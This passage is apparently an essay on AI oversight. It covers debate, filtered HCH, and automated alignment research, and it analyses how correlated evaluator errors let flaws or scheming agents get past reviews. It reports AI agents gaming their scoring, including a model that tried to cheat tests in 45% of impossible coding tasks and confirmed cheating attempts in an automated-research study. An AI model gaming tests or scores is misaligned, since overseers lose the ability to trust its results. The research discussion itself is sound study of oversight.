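Buhl and colleagues suggest gathering evidence about the human judges from trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where experimenters know the answers. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other fields, that people may have unknown biases, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument to establish.

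A protocol can reduce what must be assumed about the human in two ways. It can leave out questions that involve value judgements, and it can be used in a setting where sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least ten in one run is about one in nine million. But systematic errors aren't independent. If one run in ten contained exactly ten bad actions and the rest contained none, the average would still be 0.1%, and sabotage could succeed in 10% of runs. So developers need to know both how often the human is wrong and whether her errors would cluster in the same piece of research.

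Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional biases to matter less in AI research, though they think other reasoning errors will remain. Irving, a co-author, raised a more specific worry in his reply to Steiner. Many organisations intend to rely on scalable oversight when AI systems do safety research, and people like to believe a new safety scheme will succeed.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for departing from practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. It argues that alignment researchers tend to use them to justify a system they have already developed. This matters for the assumption about the human because an error rate measured once may become inaccurate as training changes what the debaters ask. The sketch includes continued training, but this relies on the same kind of human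 judgement to correct the agent. Buhl and colleagues say their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### What developers could test

Replacing "is this perspective good enough?" with a stated property is progress only if developers can test the property without relying on the judgement in doubt. The overseers' error rate on the final questions of debates meets this requirement better than most properties. Tests with known answers can't include a fair sample of the hard questions that developers need overseers for. But a debate about a hard question ends in small questions, which developers can sample at random. People who read the surrounding material or make measurements can then check the overseers' answers.

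If developers check 3,000 answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 0.1%. At an hour per answer, this would take one person about a year and a half. The 0.1% bound would no longer hold if training changed the questions, and the check would miss any error that the checkers share. A low average error rate could also hide a few debates in which nearly every answer is wrong, so developers should sample several questions from each debate.

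However, a low error rate doesn't show that the overseers together know enough. A group can translate a French sentence badly even though each member answers her own questions correctly. In Irving's terms, $\varepsilon$ is zero but $M(H)$ is still wrong. Something similar can happen in a debate if Alice uses a word in different senses in different subclaims. An overseer who sees only one subclaim can't notice this, and Buhl and colleagues point out that prover-estimator debate may not catch it.

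Developers therefore also need evidence that correct small answers combine into a correct large one. They can test this on tasks they can do themselves. For questions that only $M$ could settle, they can't run $M$ to see whether it is right, so they would have to rely on a theoretical argument about its structure or on another evaluator.

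## Can a stronger evaluator vouch for the human?

A stronger evaluator could be a large group of overseers working together, or an AI model that judges better than people do. Either might notice gaps that no single person would, but the group may have inherited its members' faults, and the model may have inherited the faults of the people whose approval was used to train it.

### Filtered HCH

Christiano worked out how HCH might check its own work. He worried about ideas that spread from copy to copy inside a very large tree. In a tree of $10^{100}$ people, competition between ideas could be a stronger selective force than the evolution that produced humans, and the winning ideas might work against the tree's purpose.

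His solution uses two procedures that call each other. Filtered HCH answers questions. The Filter examines transcripts, which record every question, subquestion and answer.

1. Filtered HCH works out an answer, sending any subquestions to further copies of filtered HCH.
2. The Filter takes the transcript of this work and asks filtered HCH for the best argument that something is wrong with it.
3. The Filter asks filtered HCH whether the transcript is problematic in light of that argument.
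4. The Filter runs this check three times and follows the majority. If the majority finds a problem, filtered HCH returns a special symbol instead of its answer.

The same kind of group answers questions and checks transcripts. People who answer rely on what other copies tell them, while people who check assume that the transcript might mislead them. Every call has a limited budget, so the calls eventually have to end, and nobody checks the last people to answer.

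Suppose a computation of a certain size goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever its input and whatever happened in earlier calls. A check takes more work, say $k$ times as much, so it goes wrong with probability of about $k\varepsilon$. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three checks do:

$$3(k\varepsilon)^2(1-k\varepsilon) + (k\varepsilon)^3 \approx 3k^2\varepsilon^2.$$

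With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this gives:

| Work in a check, compared with the original ($k$) | One check goes wrong | The vote goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 10 billion |
| 100 times | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| 1,000 times | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million |

In the last row, the vote is wrong more often than the original computation. The Filter therefore helps only if $k^2\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1. Voting also works well here because "is there a problem?" has only two answers. Three good answers to an open question may differ too much to be counted as votes.

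The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. An attack that usually misleads whoever reads it will usually make the vote come out wrong too. The checkers are especially at risk because the transcript they have to read may contain the argument that corrupted the tree.

For this case, Christiano relied partly on restricting the overseers. If every member of the tree behaves well on all the small inputs she sees, a malicious process can exist only as a pattern in the messages between members, much as a harmful program can run on a computer with no faulty parts. The hope seems to be that only a small part of the computation can be malicious, and that a small group can find it because the group has too few people to run the malicious process itself. The Filter would also have to be universal in the sense of *Towards formalizing universality*, so that it knows whatever the malicious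 process knows about how that process's plan would work. A researcher who summarised the proposal said he didn't understand this part well and wanted a concrete example.

### What the Filter takes for granted

One later account of the Filter describes a hypothetical HCH team that has spent ten years improving social welfare. The team proposes turning everyone's skin blue, because this does better on its own measures of welfare than anything it has tried. A council of people thinks of a plausible reason for the plan and approves it, with terrible results. The Filter would have stopped the plan by consulting medical data and literature, which the team's measures leave out.

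A commenter asked how this was better than telling the human overseers to be cautious. In the story, the Filter does better than the council because it knows more. A filter made of restricted overseers could also look things up, so it might recover facts that the tree missed. But if none of the overseers can notice a second meaning in a request, all three checks will find nothing wrong.

So filtered HCH might show that a tree of adequate overseers did its work properly, but it can't show that the overseers were adequate, because their judgement determines what counts as a problem.

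### Choosing whom to amplify

Perhaps developers could avoid this by starting with an exceptionally good person. An online discussion considered how many people would have enough "metaphilosophical competence", roughly the ability to tell whether you are reasoning well about questions that have no agreed method. The participants imagined multiplying one person's abilities by a million billion. The person who opened the discussion tentatively guessed that fewer than 100 people alive, and perhaps none, would probably avoid an irreversible catastrophe with their abilities multiplied this way.

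The participants worried mainly about what they called an epistemic pit, a mistaken view that takes someone an extremely long time to leave. One example was a man who is selfish because he believes everyone else is. Other people respond by treating him selfishly, which confirms his belief. He could discover his mistake by experimenting with generosity, but he might not try it even if he could think better.

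Another participant thought the difficulty might be recognising who has a good enough start, since this probably takes much of the same competence. Anyone who lacks it may confidently choose the wrong person. A commenter asked how people would know if all of humanity were already in a pit, because a belief that nobody will give up looks the same to the people who hold it whether it is true or false. A stronger evaluator doesn't end this regress, because somebody still has to decide whether its judgement is better or just more confident.

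But people can often recognise improvements they couldn't have produced. A student can check a proof she would never have found, and a weak chess player can see which of two masters wins. One participant in the discussion argued that an amplified person wouldn't need to have the right ideas already. She could create many people to generate ideas, let those who disagree compete, and accept the winners' views. She could also let the world continue its present deliberations. He thought more than 1% of people would do that, so far more than 100 people must be safe to amplify.

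I find this persuasive where success is visible, as it is in chess, or where each step can be checked, as in a proof.

It is weaker for questions about how to reason, where no result shows who was right. Small mistakes can also add up. Someone who correctly recognises an improvement 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of making no mistakes in 100 steps, though a later step may reveal an earlier mistake. One participant pointed out that ordinary philosophical progress at least has a track record, although it has been slow and has sometimes gone backwards.

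Developers are better able than restricted overseers to recognise an improved evaluator, at least on tasks they understand, because they can compare two whole pieces of work.

### Work that people systematically misjudge

Several AI companies and researchers hope to use AI systems as the stronger evaluator. In one version of the plan, each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to find out whether the next is safe, and the agents gradually take over more of the research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective.

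The concern is tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph has no precise criteria either, but people do it reliably. It is much harder to judge how well an honesty test predicts a more capable AI's behaviour when the stakes are real. Developers can't settle this by giving the AI a chance to cause serious harm and watching what happens.

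People have made mistakes of this kind throughout the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Physicists had time to correct this mistake, but developers who wrongly conclude that a dangerous AI is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues give four main reasons why errors in AI-produced research may be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that wouldn't occur to a human reviewer, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow at all. Finally, agents that share weights, data and training are likely to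 make the same mistakes. The volume of AI research also puts reviewers under pressure to work quickly, which makes the problem worse.

There is still little direct evidence for these concerns. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. This shows that the model is willing to cut corners, but people caught it, and the paper accepts that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. An AI that makes different mistakes from people could even be useful as an evaluator, because it may find faults that every human reviewer overlooks. Training it on human approval would tend to destroy this advantage.

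### When errors go together

Adding more evaluators helps only if they miss different things. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in a piece of research. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same flaw only 0.1% of the time. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all three share. They will all miss the 5% of flaws that fall in the blind spot, and occasionally another one:

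$$0.05 + 0.95\left(\frac{0.05}{0.95}\right)^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

So about 5% of flaws get past everyone, fifty times as many as before. More reviewers barely change this:

| Number of reviewers | Flaws that all miss, if misses are independent | Flaws that all miss, if half the misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5.00% |

Copies of one restricted overseer probably share far more than half of their misses.

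Bowkis and colleagues point out that shared assumptions cause a similar problem when researchers combine evidence, even if each study is sound. In their example, ten papers each provide some evidence that an AI agent isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how such agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the initial chance of scheming is 10%, and that each paper wrongly clears a scheming agent one time in five but always clears a safe one. If the papers are independent and all ten clear the agent, the chance of scheming falls to about one in 88 million. If there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would clear any agent, the chance of scheming falls only to about one in 180.

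Developers may not be able to find these connections by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if you toss two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether they match are pairwise independent, but any two of these facts determine the third. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

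An evaluator could select a few key studies so that people have less to combine, but then people have to trust its selection. A commenter on an online post of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* doubted that better methods of combining evidence would be enough. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft sometimes flew into the ground while the autopilot worked exactly as specified. Engineers had tested whether the automation met its specification, but it took researchers from another field to ask whether pilots understood what it was doing. A group of restricted overseers could likewise agree on every question they thought to ask and still miss an important one.

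### Evaluating the work or the process

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the research itself, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how an AI system produced it. Scalable oversight can help people judge the output. To judge the process, they can study how an AI's behaviour carries over from training to new situations, or try to make its internal workings transparent. On this account, people may have good reason to trust research they can't fully follow, as a patient can trust a laboratory result if she knows the laboratory is reliable.

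Carlsmith suggests using AI systems for extensive empirical research on these evaluation methods, which could test which forms of oversight work, which signs of scheming are reliable, and when good behaviour generalises. He discusses these problems before considering that the AI systems doing the research may themselves be scheming, a possibility that makes their results harder to trust.

This is a promising place to start, because an experiment can show that the people running it are wrong. Experiments help less with the last step, which goes from questions they can settle to questions they can't. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about training an AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the AI may learn to predict a flawed measure very accurately. To find out, developers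 need either a good theory of how abilities carry over or a way to judge the new tests directly.

Experimenters could at least test an evaluator on finished research that it hasn't seen. Bowkis and colleagues propose using projects whose results came out after the model's training data ends. The model would have to make the same uncertain judgements as the original researchers, while the experimenters would already know the results.

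### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Some of the best evidence for optimism comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026). They asked AI agents to fix ten known problems with AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them on a small model and shared the results.

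A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks, or standard tests. For a benchmark $b$ with a maximum score of 1, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when progress is uneven. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another gives 40% overall, and making no progress on one benchmark gives zero.

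On all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and the agents found a better one for each, in 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The comparison favours the agents because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

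Chen and colleagues also asked a weaker model to improve a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a training method that raised the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. So an evaluator may not need to be more capable than the system it helps to correct, if it has a good measure to work with.

### Where the scores came from

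In a version of the study on Anthropic's research blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues write that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The other version speaks more cautiously of benchmarks chosen in advance "rather than open-ended human judgment". The cautious wording is more accurate, because people and AI models both had a part in the scores:

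| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing and inspecting the benchmarks | People |
| Proposing the training methods | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Approving the code before training | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Running and judging conversations that probe for bad behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Confirming suspected cheating | Claude Opus 4.8 |

The scores were largely independent of the agents that proposed the methods. The agents never saw the test questions, and the operating system blocked their access to the hidden benchmark. They could easily have failed, unlike Roxanne's fuel gauge when she tests it against itself.

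The scores depended more on human judgement, because Chen and colleagues read about 25 questions and 25 responses from each benchmark before accepting it, to check that the labels were right and that it measured the intended behaviour. If 25 randomly chosen labels all look right, as many as 11% of the labels could still be wrong (at 95% confidence), and the inspectors would miss any error they shared. The hidden benchmark also had to test the same mechanism as the others, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure could pass without affecting a model that lies because someone instructs it to.

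In the probing conversations, one Claude model judged the results of methods that another Claude model had devised. Chen and colleagues didn't use these conversations to choose the methods in their main experiments, which makes the conversations a fairer test, but the two models may share blind spots. Shared blind spots could also affect the count of cheating. The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly resubmissions of a method in the hope of a luckier score, but this figure would leave out any cheating that Claude failed to recognise.

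The requirement to preserve general ability was looser than it sounds. The trained models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used so few test questions that it could reliably rule out only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

None of this accounts for the main result, because several different measures improved together, including some that used fixed rules instead of a judge. But the study began with problems people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose them partly because of the dangers that Bowkis and colleagues describe, and say their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. AI agents can make rapid progress towards a target that people have good reason to accept, but this doesn't show how people should judge a target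 they don't understand.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier project that led to a similar conclusion. Anthropic found that automated research was already practical on problems with a gradable outcome, and that the bottleneck was moving from having ideas to designing evaluations. Its agents also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't foreseen. Arcadia Impact's case studies in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* suggest that people can't easily make up for a poor measure by reading the agents' work. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression.

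Independent checks are also uncommon in automated research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released what others would need to reproduce a run. None of the language-model systems had an externally validated check inside its research loop. In one chemistry system from 2023, GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

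Developers of a restricted overseer could still borrow the method that Chen and colleagues used. AI agents could search for better ways to split up requests, and people who had read each request in full could supply the answers for scoring. The agents might find a way to preserve second meanings that no human had thought of. The developers wouldn't have to trust the agents' claims, because the scores would show whether the new method worked on requests that people can read and judge themselves.
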